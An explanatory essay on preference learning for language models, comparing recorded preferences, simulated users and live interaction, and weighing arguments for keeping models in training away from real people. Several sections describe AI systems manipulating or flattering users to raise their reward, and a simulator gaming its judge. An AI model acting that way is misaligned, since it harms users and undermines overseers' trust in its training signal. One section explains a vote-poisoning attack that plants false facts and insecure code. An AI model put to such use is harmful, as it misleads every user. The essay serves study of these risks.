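# How limiting a model's access to real people affects what it learns about human values

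## Three ways a model can learn what people want

Value learning means inferring from people's behaviour or judgements what they want, and acting on it. For a language model, this happens late in training. A developer first trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The resulting model can write fluently about almost anything, but may not be much use to the person typing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception held by half of all people, which a good assistant should know about but not assert in half of its answers. Selecting the good behaviour from everything the network can produce takes a further stage of training, guided by human judgement.

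A model can learn from people's judgements in three ways. Developers can collect the judgements before training and reuse them (recorded preferences), have a second language model play the human in the conversation (a simulated user), or let real people talk to the current version of the model and train on their reactions (live interaction). A developer who keeps a model away from people gives up live interaction and relies on the other two. How much less the model learns as a result depends partly on how the developer uses judgements in training.

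### Preference pairs and the score behind them

Researchers describe a language model in training as a policy, a rule that takes a prompt and gives every possible response a probability. To know which probabilities to raise or lower during training, the developer needs a measure of how good a response is, but people are bad at scoring responses directly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that raters struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked the raters to choose among responses instead. The usual unit of data is now the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the rater preferred.

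Raters disagree a lot. When the OpenAI researchers each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with the labellers they had hired 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts typical agreement between people at around 70%.

Any method that learns from such choices has to expect noise, and the common way to do so is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, its reward r, and treats a choice between responses A and B as the toss of a weighted coin:

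P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) )

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparing two answers to a question can show which is better but never whether either is good. The formula also doesn't distinguish between one person who wavers, choosing A 73 times out of 100, and a group in which 73 people in 100 firmly want A and the other 27 just as firmly want B. Giving each response a single score is harmless in the first case but not in the second.

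A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually start from the language model itself, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the network until its scores predict the raters' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the response the rater chose. This penalty is 0.31 if the network scored that response 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower. After fitting, the reward model can score responses that no person has seen, which is its purpose, but nothing guarantees that those scores are right.

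### Two training recipes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, but the recipe is short:

1. Fine-tune the text-predicting model on good example responses. The result is the starting policy, which also serves as a reference later.
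2. Have that policy write pairs of responses, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices.
3. Let the policy write new responses, score each one with the reward model, and raise the probability of those that score well.

The third step has a brake on it. Training maximises the average, over the policy's responses, of

r(response) − β · log( p(response) / p₀(response) )

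where p is the probability of the response under the policy as it now stands, p₀ is its probability under the reference, and β sets the strength of the brake. If the policy has come to produce some response far more often than the reference did, that response has to earn a higher reward to justify it. Rafailov and colleagues explain why the brake matters: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and an unrestrained policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

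Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the quantity above gives each response the probability

p(response) = p₀(response) · exp( r(response) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solve this for the reward and it becomes β · log(p / p₀), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Calculating that extra term would be very expensive. But Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that requires a policy, a reference and a list of pairs:

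loss = −log σ( β · log( p(W) / p₀(W) ) − β · log( p(L) / p₀(L) ) )

W is the response the rater preferred, and L is the one the rater rejected. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with z as the reward gap. Each update makes W more probable and L less probable, and pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a β of 0.1 for DPO. At that value, an implied reward gap of 1 requires the odds of W against L to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, over the reference. A shift of roughly 5% in the probability of each of 200 tokens (words or fragments of words) is enough, because the shifts multiply across the response.

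In DPO as Rafailov and colleagues first described it, the policy learns only from an existing dataset of responses and generates none of its own during training. The responses in the dataset come from an earlier version of the model or from a different model.

### What each source supplies

A recorded preference is a person's judgment of a past response. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an unusually rich set of these judgments, the PRISM dataset, for which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated the answers of 21 models that were at the frontier in 2023. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings, along with each participant's account of their values and of how an AI system should behave. These are real opinions from a wide range of people, but they are about 2023 models that were instructed to stay below 50 words, and a developer cannot find out from the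 dataset what a participant would have thought of a different answer. That requires going back to the participant, which Kirk and colleagues did two years later for 530 of them.

Records can include people's reactions as well as their ratings. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chat logs, using only users' follow-up messages as feedback. Their method calculates the probability of each token in the logged answer twice, first without the user's follow-up message and then with it. Training then raises or lowers each token's probability depending on whether the follow-up made it more or less likely. In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains, so training makes the extra words less likely. The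 people in these logs were reacting naturally to answers to their own requests, but those answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, while the models being trained were from the Qwen and Olmo families.

A simulated user is a model that predicts how a person would react to the model in training. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their returning participants, using that person's profile, and do the same experiment of chatting with four models and judging them. A developer can run such a simulator at any time on any version of the model in training, and it can respond to answers that no archive contains. The accuracy of its predictions depends on how the developer built it, and the method that takes the least effort is to give a model only instructions.

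Live interaction supplies a person's reaction to what the model has just done. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model on such reactions. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company releases the current version to customers, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it again, all in about five hours. Customers don't have to fill in a rating form, because the company can observe whether the code Composer wrote stays in the project and whether the customer's next message is a complaint. A hired rater who compares new outputs from the current model also provides live reactions, but has less at stake than a programmer whose code has to run.

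### Fresh responses and fresh people

Research papers divide training methods into online and offline. Online training usually doesn't involve people, though the name can suggest that it does. The term mixes two separate questions: whether an older model or the current one wrote the response being judged, and whether a live person, a reward model or a simulator judges it.

Guo and colleagues call training online if the current policy writes the responses and a preference function judges them immediately. That function can be human labellers, a reward model or a language model acting as annotator. In their own method, the policy writes two responses at each step, and a language model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, picks the better one.

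Ziegler and colleagues, five years earlier, used "online" more narrowly. In their "online data collection", people labelled new samples throughout training. They refitted the reward model 19 times and paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. They called it offline if all the labels were collected at the start, from samples of the original model, even though the policy kept writing new responses for the reward model to score. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls that same arrangement of policy and reward model online, while *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) calls it offline. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from either term alone whether people were giving labels during training.

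People are absent from training mainly because of cost. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Dong, Xiong and colleagues would ideally have a representative group of human labellers answer throughout training. They could not afford one, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used its answers instead. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the outside evaluator is most often a model that imitates human evaluations.

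Asghari and colleagues update the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, so it learns from fresh responses, but the "human" choices between those responses are simulated. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro scores both responses, and a choice is then sampled using the Bradley–Terry model. They report that fewer than 20,000 choices match the performance their offline baseline reaches with 200,000. The same simulator also judges the final comparison, so this is a tenfold reduction in the choices needed to score well on the simulator. They argue that the result is likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the nine-billion-parameter policy and makes complex choices as a result. That is a reasonable hope, but they did not test it with people.

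Some methods go back to people for more feedback during training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes "iterated online RLHF", in which developers add human comparisons of the updated model's outputs to the existing data, then train new preference models and new policies. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, limit this contact further. They train against a stand-in for the expert until the policy starts to exploit the stand-in's errors, then collect fresh expert feedback on a small number of outputs and use it to correct the stand-in before resuming training.

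| Training method | Who wrote the responses | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | An older or different model | People, before training began |
| Learning from logged conversations | An older or different model | Real users, in messages already on file |
| RLHF with a fixed reward model | The current model | A reward model fitted to old human choices |
| Online AI feedback | The current model | A language model with instructions |
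| Online RLHF on simulated choices | The current model | A simulator, by way of a reward model |
| Iterated online RLHF | A recent version of the model | People in repeated rounds, with a reward model in between |
| Cursor's real-time training | The current model | Live users, by what they do next |

Only the methods in the last two rows collect new human judgements. Those in the three rows above collect new responses but rely on existing judgements. The new responses still seem to help, and several groups have measured by how much. But a frozen reward model cannot learn that people have changed their minds, or that they dislike a habit the policy has just acquired. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* treats the stand-in as a second choice because human judgement stays reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, while the stand-in's judgement is less dependable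 there.

The recorded preferences in the first row may not all come from people. Guo and colleagues note that the annotators behind a preference dataset may be human or AI.

### What would count as having learned people's values

Immediate approval, meaning that people like a response when they see it, is the easiest thing to measure and is what most preference data records. Ziegler and colleagues saw the limits of this measure when they trained models to summarise news articles and forum posts. After 60,000 human comparisons, the models had become what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, though not to the article's first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were looking for copied text as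 a quick test of accuracy. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters that trained it, because a good result shows that the model fits the raters but not whether the ratings capture what people care about.

A stricter standard is whether the model gives a particular person what that person would choose. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their update raises the current user's hidden reward, under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model uses those replies. They tested this personal adaptation on simulated users with distinct tastes, which shows that the method can learn a preference someone has written into a simulator.

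Developers who must ship one model to everybody tend to care about its average ranking across a population. A model can rank first on this measure and still never agree with some individuals. In the earlier example, 73 people want A and 27 want B. A model that always answers A will beat one that always answers B in any poll, but it will disappoint the same 27 people every time. In practice the two measures may be closer. Kirk and colleagues' participants preferred a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings to a generic one, and tuning to each participant's own ratings added only a marginal gain. The difference is large, however, when judging a simulator. Their simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as real participants, but their accuracy in predicting individual choices fell far short of people's own consistency. A developer could have used them to rank models,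 but not to find out what a given person would say.

The last candidate is benefit on later reflection, meaning whether people would still endorse the response after living with its results. Of the four, it is probably the closest to what people ordinarily mean by "values", and it has the least data. Kirk and colleagues found that preference tuning made their models more verbose, more likely to seek a relationship with the user and more sycophantic (agreeing or flattering more than accuracy or the user's interest warrants). Participants rewarded these traits in sessions averaging 52 minutes, which were too short to detect the long-term effects that Kirk and colleagues worry about.

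Cursor gets a little closer. In a comparison between versions, live training raised the share of Composer's edits that persisted in customers' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. An edit's persistence is better evidence of its quality than a customer's pleased first reaction. But programming is an easier case because bad code tends to break, and even there most of the feedback arrives within an hour. Someone who asks a model whether to leave a job may not know for a year whether the advice was good, and none of the methods in the table includes a follow-up to find out.

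## The case for keeping a model in training away from real people

Safety researchers have several objections to letting real people interact live with an unfinished model, and these objections support different remedies. Some support no contact, where the model learns only from records or simulated users. Others support only delayed contact, where the developer trains and tests the model on stored data before people interact with it, or supervised contact, where people take part during training but the developer chooses them and checks their feedback before using it.

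### Practising on people

A model that learns by trial and error has to try replies to find out whether they work, and some will be bad. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots with Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each possible next word and favours the highest estimate. Estimates for rarely tried words are noisy, so the highest one is often too high. In live training, the model corrects such an error by trying the overrated word, getting a poor reaction and lowering its estimate, but each correction means giving a real person a bad reply. Jaques and colleagues concluded that a system learning from people must learn offline and pass tests before release. As a warning, they cite a Microsoft chatbot that began expressing admiration for Hitler within 24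 hours of its release in 2016, after which the company deleted it.

The researchers had people chat with more than 40 dialogue models over several months, which produced 14,232 pairs of user message and reply. They then trained new models on this fixed batch, rewarding replies that had drawn cheerful messages, laughter or longer conversations, and 90 paid workers talked to the new models and rated them. The model trained with plain Q-learning did badly because it could not test the replies it overrated. It asked a question at every turn, made its replies as long as allowed and produced phrases like "where did you say to me?" Adding a penalty for drifting away from the pre-trained model, similar to the one used in RLHF, raised the total rating from around 11 to around 14 out of 35.

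This is a case for delaying a model's contact with people, but a weak one for preventing it, since people supplied the batch and judged the outcome. A developer can also test every new version before release and still train on live reactions, as Cursor does in its five-hour cycle. The disagreement is then about how much the tests catch and how much harm the missed problems do. A customer can usually undo a bad code edit, but bad advice to someone in distress may harm them before anyone sees a pattern.

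### When changing the person pays

Suppose the model passes every test and is never rude. There is still a problem with training it on people's reactions, and it comes from the structure of the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-part test: a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause it, and if the event in turn increases the system's reward. For a chatbot that learns from ratings, the causal diagram has two routes:

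- response → rating
- response → person's state → rating

A response can earn its rating by pleasing the person as they are or by changing their state, which covers beliefs, mood, tastes and anything else that affects how they rate. The training signal is the same number in both cases, so it doesn't favour pleasing the person over changing them.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram allows an incentive to control some variable exactly when a path runs from the system's decision, through that variable, to the reward. In their example, a recommender chooses posts to get clicks, and it may do better by making users emotional if emotional users click more predictably. The theorem can rule an incentive out, but it can't establish that a given system has one, because that depends on numerical details the diagram leaves out.

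*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple numerical example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one gives a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives +100. The total is −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the total reward from Bob's reactions over three or more rounds will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start. The paper also proves a more general result for a person with two possible states, where the change is irreversible. If the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by making the change.

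Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. Changing the real user then doesn't increase the reward, because the real user no longer supplies it. A reward model fitted to recorded preferences likewise removes a chatbot's incentive to change its users. This incentive is the best safety argument for keeping live reactions out of training altogether, because live ratings create it and testing before release cannot remove it.

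But training on predicted clicks instead of real users' clicks works only if the predictions come from data that earlier recommendations haven't influenced. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly fit user models to past clicks, which already reflect how earlier recommendations changed people. A system trained on those predictions will then adapt to the ways people can be influenced, which is what the method was meant to prevent. *Agent Incentives* had allowed for this by requiring the user model to predict what the original user would click, for instance by learning from posts offered one at a time. By the same reasoning, ratings from the end of a long conversation are riskier training data than ratings of a first reply.

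Relying on old judgements can also keep people from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the policy that best satisfies those preferences will keep him one and draw him back if he drifts away. Asking him again later may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he may repeat the same preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns that a patient initially approves of unhealthy thought patterns and keeps encouraging them after he would have begun to question them.

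Judging each answer on its own doesn't help much either. Flattery, an authoritative tone or a missing fact can still mislead a rater who sees only one response. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for AI systems serving people whose preferences change. Each objective either left room for unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best policy. Because they designed their examples to expose failures, the comparison shows that none of the eight is guaranteed to avoid both problems, but not how often a real chatbot would go wrong.

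The best argument against removing contact is that the developer could change the training objective instead. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes a system that treats feedback as evidence about a fixed intention rather than as the reward. Under certain assumptions, such a system has an incentive to influence the feedback only to make it more informative, which would make supervised contact reasonable. But the designer must correctly specify how feedback relates to intention, the method can require a lot of computation, and a system that seeks information might get it in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user. None of the training methods in the earlier table uses this approach.

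### Learners that change their own data

A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change a system causes in its own future inputs. Sometimes causing this shift is the system's purpose, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake, preventing the crash it predicted.

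Many learning algorithms don't exploit such shifts, because each update considers only the present error. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner doesn't act on it. They tested how well it stays hidden in a small game where a learner cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner trained on the present round alone should defect every time, and with ordinary training it did. Then they added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, giving up immediate reward to improve later rounds, although the reward hadn't changed. In a simulated news service, adding population-based training made accuracy rise faster and users' interests drift further.

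Training on stored data is a common way to hide the incentive, but Krueger and colleagues consider it "potentially brittle". Their result suggests that it could fail if a company trains every version of a chatbot offline and then keeps whichever version retains the most users. That choice is a selection step of the same kind, and it could favour models that change people even though no model trained on a live reaction. Anyone who wants to keep models away from people for this reason would have to restrict how the company picks its models as well as what it trains them on.

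Users' preferences would still shift even if the model did not learn from them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) used the same news simulation with a training method that removes the incentive to change users, and their preferences still drifted, though more slowly. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, and in the simulation repeated exposure strengthens a taste. A chatbot that millions of people use will probably affect them too, whether or not it is learning from them, and a developer who collects no new data will not notice. This seems to me an argument for supervised contact, in which people measure what is happening to users but don't feed the measurements straight back into training.

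### Stored data and live streams

Developers can check recorded data before training a model on it. In a follow-up study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues collected 46,061 pairs of message and reply, then removed profanities, one-character messages and invalid inputs. This removed about 2% of the pairs, leaving 45,179. Developers can also reuse a fixed batch of data. In the earlier study, the researchers trained eight chatbots on the same conversations, each with a different reward, and found that rewarding positive sentiment in users' messages produced the best-rated chatbot. Rewarding users' explicit votes did worse because people seldom voted. In live training, each chatbot would have needed its own round of conversations with people before it had been tested.

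Training a model on live interactions with users lets strangers influence what it learns. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that one ordinary user can change a model's behaviour for everybody, using only prompts and the upvote and downvote buttons. The attacker writes a prompt to which the model sometimes gives the false answer the attacker wants, then votes to reinforce that answer whenever it appears. The change persists once the developer trains the model on those votes. Hillel and colleagues used this method to plant invented facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news.

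Freezing the data doesn't stop this attack. A plausible piece of financial news contains no profanity, so it would pass the filter that Jaques and colleagues used, and a poisoned vote does as much harm in a fixed dataset as in live feedback. The pause between collecting feedback and training on it protects the model if someone uses that time to look for suspicious patterns. So the argument supports delayed contact, or supervised contact with raters the developer knows. A five-hour training cycle leaves little time to check the feedback or the raters.

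### Consent

Many people whose conversations train these models never deliberately chose to take part. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all six train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. The terms were also hard to find, with OpenAI's spread over at least six documents. Jennifer King, the study's lead author, warned in an article from Stanford University (2025) that developers may collect and train on sensitive information that people share in chats.

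Every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default, according to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic was an exception until it changed its terms in the late summer of 2025. It now keeps the data of users who don't opt out for five years instead of 30 days, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026). Google users who opt out by turning off the "Keep Activity" setting generally lose their saved chats, which makes it hard to resume a conversation.

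The concern about consent applies to stored chats as much as to live interaction. Training on a chat four years later may be further from what the person expected than training on it the same afternoon. Simulated users raise the same concern if the developer built the simulator from real people's messages. Developers can remedy missing consent by asking for it, as researchers do when they recruit participants, and that is a form of supervised contact.

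### Doing without a model of people

The most radical argument applies to recorded preferences and simulated users as well as live ones. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, recommend more work on advanced AI that does not model human beings at all, mainly because an AI's work is harder to check when it does. Suppose an AI designs a transit system that experts find convincing. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about people, the design probably looks good because it is good. But an AI that has also learned what people approve of may have fitted the design to the experts' judgement. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers, where a higher score is weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

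They also worry that a programming error could reverse a system's goal. The result would probably be useless if the system solves abstract puzzles, but it could be horrible if the system represents human preferences in detail. Knowing what mistakes people make also helps a system serve them, but a system would need the same knowledge to deceive them.

In its strongest form, this argument requires withholding human data as well as contact with people, which rules out language models. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop a model of people than one trained in a computer-generated world. Withholding live users at the end of training removes little of what a language model knows about people. It might still matter, because it denies the model practice at finding out which arguments and phrasings work on the people now using it.

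A system with no model of humans could not learn values in the sense of inferring what people want from what they do or say. That inference needs some account of how people's judgements relate to their wants, and even a simple reward model is a predictor of human approval. A system without such a model could still carry out a task specified in other terms, such as proving theorems, but people would have to supply the values by choosing the tasks and deciding what to do with the results. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is unclear how such systems would lead to a good future, and that even the transit system in their example is hard to specify without modelling its passengers.

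They advise modeling humans very well or not at all, and deciding early which to do. A language model that never interacts with its users fits neither option. It has learned a great deal from its training text about how people think and what persuades them, but it has had less opportunity to learn what its users want from it.

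## The case for simulated users

A model without access to real users could practise on simulated ones. Supporters argue that live interaction is valuable mainly because it shows how someone reacts to what the current model has just said, and that a good enough simulator can show this without exposing anyone to an unfinished model. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, add that simulated conversations are cheap and easy to produce in bulk. By comparison, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, paid people $10 for each conversation with a writing assistant, which took 28 minutes on average.

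Simulated conversations can also be repeated exactly. A real person who has read one answer can't react to a different one as if they hadn't seen the first. With a simulator, a developer can stop a conversation after the fifth message, try several replies from that point and compare what follows. This is especially useful where experimenting on people would be wrong. In *SimAI* (2026), simulated patients hold repeated conversations with an AI therapist, which takes each patient through the same list of clinical topics. Even one such conversation between a vulnerable person and an untested chatbot would be hard to justify.

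A recorded preference pair also usually ends after one answer, so it can't show whether the answer helped with what came next. Chat logs are longer, but once the model in training replies differently from the log, the rest of the log no longer follows from what was said.

User simulators are older than large language models. Early ones were rule-based programs with a goal and a list of things still to say. AlpacaFarm, a research framework from 2023, used language models in place of the people who rate answers, but its simulated raters only chose between finished answers. Current simulators write the user's side of a whole conversation.

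### One round of training

Suh and colleagues train an assistant as follows:

1. Draw a hidden goal. A language model has already summarised what the user wanted in a real conversation from WildChat, for example to have a text rewritten concisely. The simulator receives this summary and the assistant does not.
2. Have the simulator write an opening message.
3. Let the assistant reply on the basis of the conversation alone, then let the simulator respond, and so on. The conversation ends when the simulator produces an end marker or after five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations.
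4. Give the whole conversation and the hidden goal to two judge models. Each gives a score from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward.
5. Update the assistant so that the replies in high-scoring conversations become more probable.

The last step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose four conversations about the same goal score 4, 5, 5 and 8. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the best conversation is 1.67 standard deviations above the mean and the worst is 1 below. Training makes the replies in the best conversation more likely and those in the worst less likely, in proportion to these distances. Because the score is for the whole conversation, a clumsy reply in a good conversation gets the same credit as the reply that made up for it.

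Hiding the simulated user's goal from the assistant gives it a reason to find out what the user wants. The judges know the goal and lower the conversation's score if the assistant pursued a different one, so asking a relevant question can lead to a higher score than giving a polished answer based on a guess.

### Why the simulator is the environment

Any reinforcement learning problem has a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next situation given the current one and the learner's action. For a robot, physics supplies the rule. In a conversation, the situation is everything said so far and the action is the assistant's reply. The next situation is the same conversation with that reply and the user's next message added. The assistant has already chosen the reply, so the only uncertain part is the user's message, and whatever produces that message is the transition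 rule. In symbols, the probability of a conversation is a product over its turns:

P(conversation) = ∏ P_user(message | conversation so far) · P_assistant(reply | conversation so far, message)

Training adjusts the second factor, while replacing people with a simulator changes the first. The simulator affects every turn, so small errors can accumulate until the conversation is very different from any that a person would have had. If the simulated user answers every clarifying question, the assistant gets no practice with users who ignore the question and repeat their request.

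Judge models, rather than the simulator, decide what counts as a good answer in this loop. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) gives both roles to the simulator. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. Using these ratings as the reward worked as well as training with separate judges and took less than half the computation. The simulator learned to write the assessments in a user's voice from examples by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had read real conversations and inferred what the users were thinking. Gemini labelled 85% of the users' reactions neutral, since people seldom say what they think of an answer.

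### From instructions to real messages

A role-played simulator is a general model instructed to act as a user, and it needs no human data. Wu, Galley and colleagues tell theirs to put in minimal effort, start out vague and make occasional mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". A developer can make such a simulator more realistic by taking the opening message from a real conversation and simulating only the later messages, or by adding a persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers.

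Instructions to play a user have to work against the model's earlier training, though, which rewarded it for being a helpful assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Flipping the Dialogue* with a test in which the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer would not supply it. GPT-4o, told to play the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time.

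Their alternative, UserLM, is a simulator trained on 343,951 WildChat conversations. It reverses the usual task by predicting the user's next message instead of the assistant's. GPT-4o briefly summarized each user's aim, which lets a developer steer the simulator towards a chosen task. UserLM also learns to produce an end marker where the real user stopped writing. They got better results by starting from a model with no assistant training.

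UserLM stayed in its role 94% of the time in the same trap. Naous, Laban and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses among at each token. On messages from the PRISM participants, which were new to UserLM, its perplexity was 7.4, against 20.8 for the best ordinary assistant model. When UserLM played the user in coding and maths tasks, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous, Laban and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, and it may be, but they had no human users on those tasks for comparison. UserLM also added demands missing from the original tasks, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, which could account for some of the drop.

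### Inner states, indistinguishability and profiles

A simulator that learns to copy messages may pick up someone's emojis but miss their opinion. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by rewarding the simulator for correctly describing the user's state of mind, which they divide into belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. In training, the simulator describes one of these (for instance, "disagrees with the policy"), and a judge model scores the description against what the real person wrote. They also reward full responses that make the same points as the person's own.

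HumanLM, a user simulator that infers people's states of mind, was trained on one part of a collection of 216,000 responses from 26,000 people and tested on another. The responses included news comments, book reviews, emails and chats with assistants. HumanLM beat the best alternative by 16.3% on average, but by only 4.3% on the chats, which are the closest of these to an assistant's work. Its absolute scores were also low, averaging 13.2 out of 100 for matching what the person had said. In a live test, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with replies from three simulators. HumanLM's reply was the most similar 41% of the time, against 31% and 28% for the other two. Inferring states of mind seems to help, but HumanLM is still far from predicting what a particular person will say.

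Perhaps predicting the exact reply is the wrong target, since the same person could give many reasonable ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward their simulator, Turing-RL, for being indistinguishable from the person. A judge model receives the user's history and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is), and the reward is

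(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 means the judge can't tell, and earns 0.5. Scores of 5 and above earn 0.67. The cap is there because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge considered more human than real people's.

In the human test, 360 people tried to pick out the real user's reply. They chose Turing-RL's reply over the real one 57% of the time on chat messages and 50% of the time on Reddit comments. But a simulator with ordinary fine-tuning reached 49% on chat, which suggests that people can't tell much from a single message. A simulator can also pass for someone without sharing their preferences. An assistant could get good practice at handling realistic messages from such a simulator and still learn the wrong lesson about which answers its users like.

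Other researchers give the model more detailed written instructions instead of retraining it. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, had GPT-4o read the WildChat histories of real users and write up to 15 commands for each, such as using "hmm" to indicate hesitation, with quotations to show how strongly to apply them. This produced 7,275 profiles. They then re-ran 600 real conversations with simulated users, and a judge model compared each with the original on five aspects of behaviour. The simulated user matched the real one 24.2% of the time without a profile and 45.3% with one. Technical knowledge raised both averages, because it matched in 93% of cases with or without a profile. The other four aspects matched in only 6–8% of cases without a profile and 26–39% with one. The method in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also produces written commands, but it first compresses a conversation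 into a learned numerical code. Sampling new codes produces simulated users who resemble those in the data without copying any one of them.

The newest simulator in this line, Mimesis, combines several of these ideas. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (*MIMESIS*, 2026) trained it on human conversations and on people's own reports of why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits of real users, such as gradually changing the requirements or declining to answer a clarifying question. They trained assistants against it and tested them on nine other simulated users. These assistants averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for assistants trained against GPT-5.5, and did better with all nine. The skill therefore carries over to unfamiliar simulators, but the experiment did not test whether it carries over to people.

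### CollabLLM and its 201 participants

Wu, Galley and colleagues did test their assistant on people, and theirs is the most encouraging result for simulated users. They began with a complaint about ordinary RLHF, which rewards each reply on its own. A clarifying question looks unhelpful by that standard because it postpones the answer. Their reward for a reply is instead the average, over simulated continuations of the conversation, of

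task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + a judge model's rating of the interaction

Task success can mean, for example, that the final code passes its tests. The middle term penalises length, and for coding and maths they set λ at 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. To limit computation, they simulate only two turns ahead and average three continuations. Even so, their document-editing data covers 2,303 turns with at least two candidate replies at each, which requires at least 13,818 continuations. Hiring people to produce them would have been slow and expensive.

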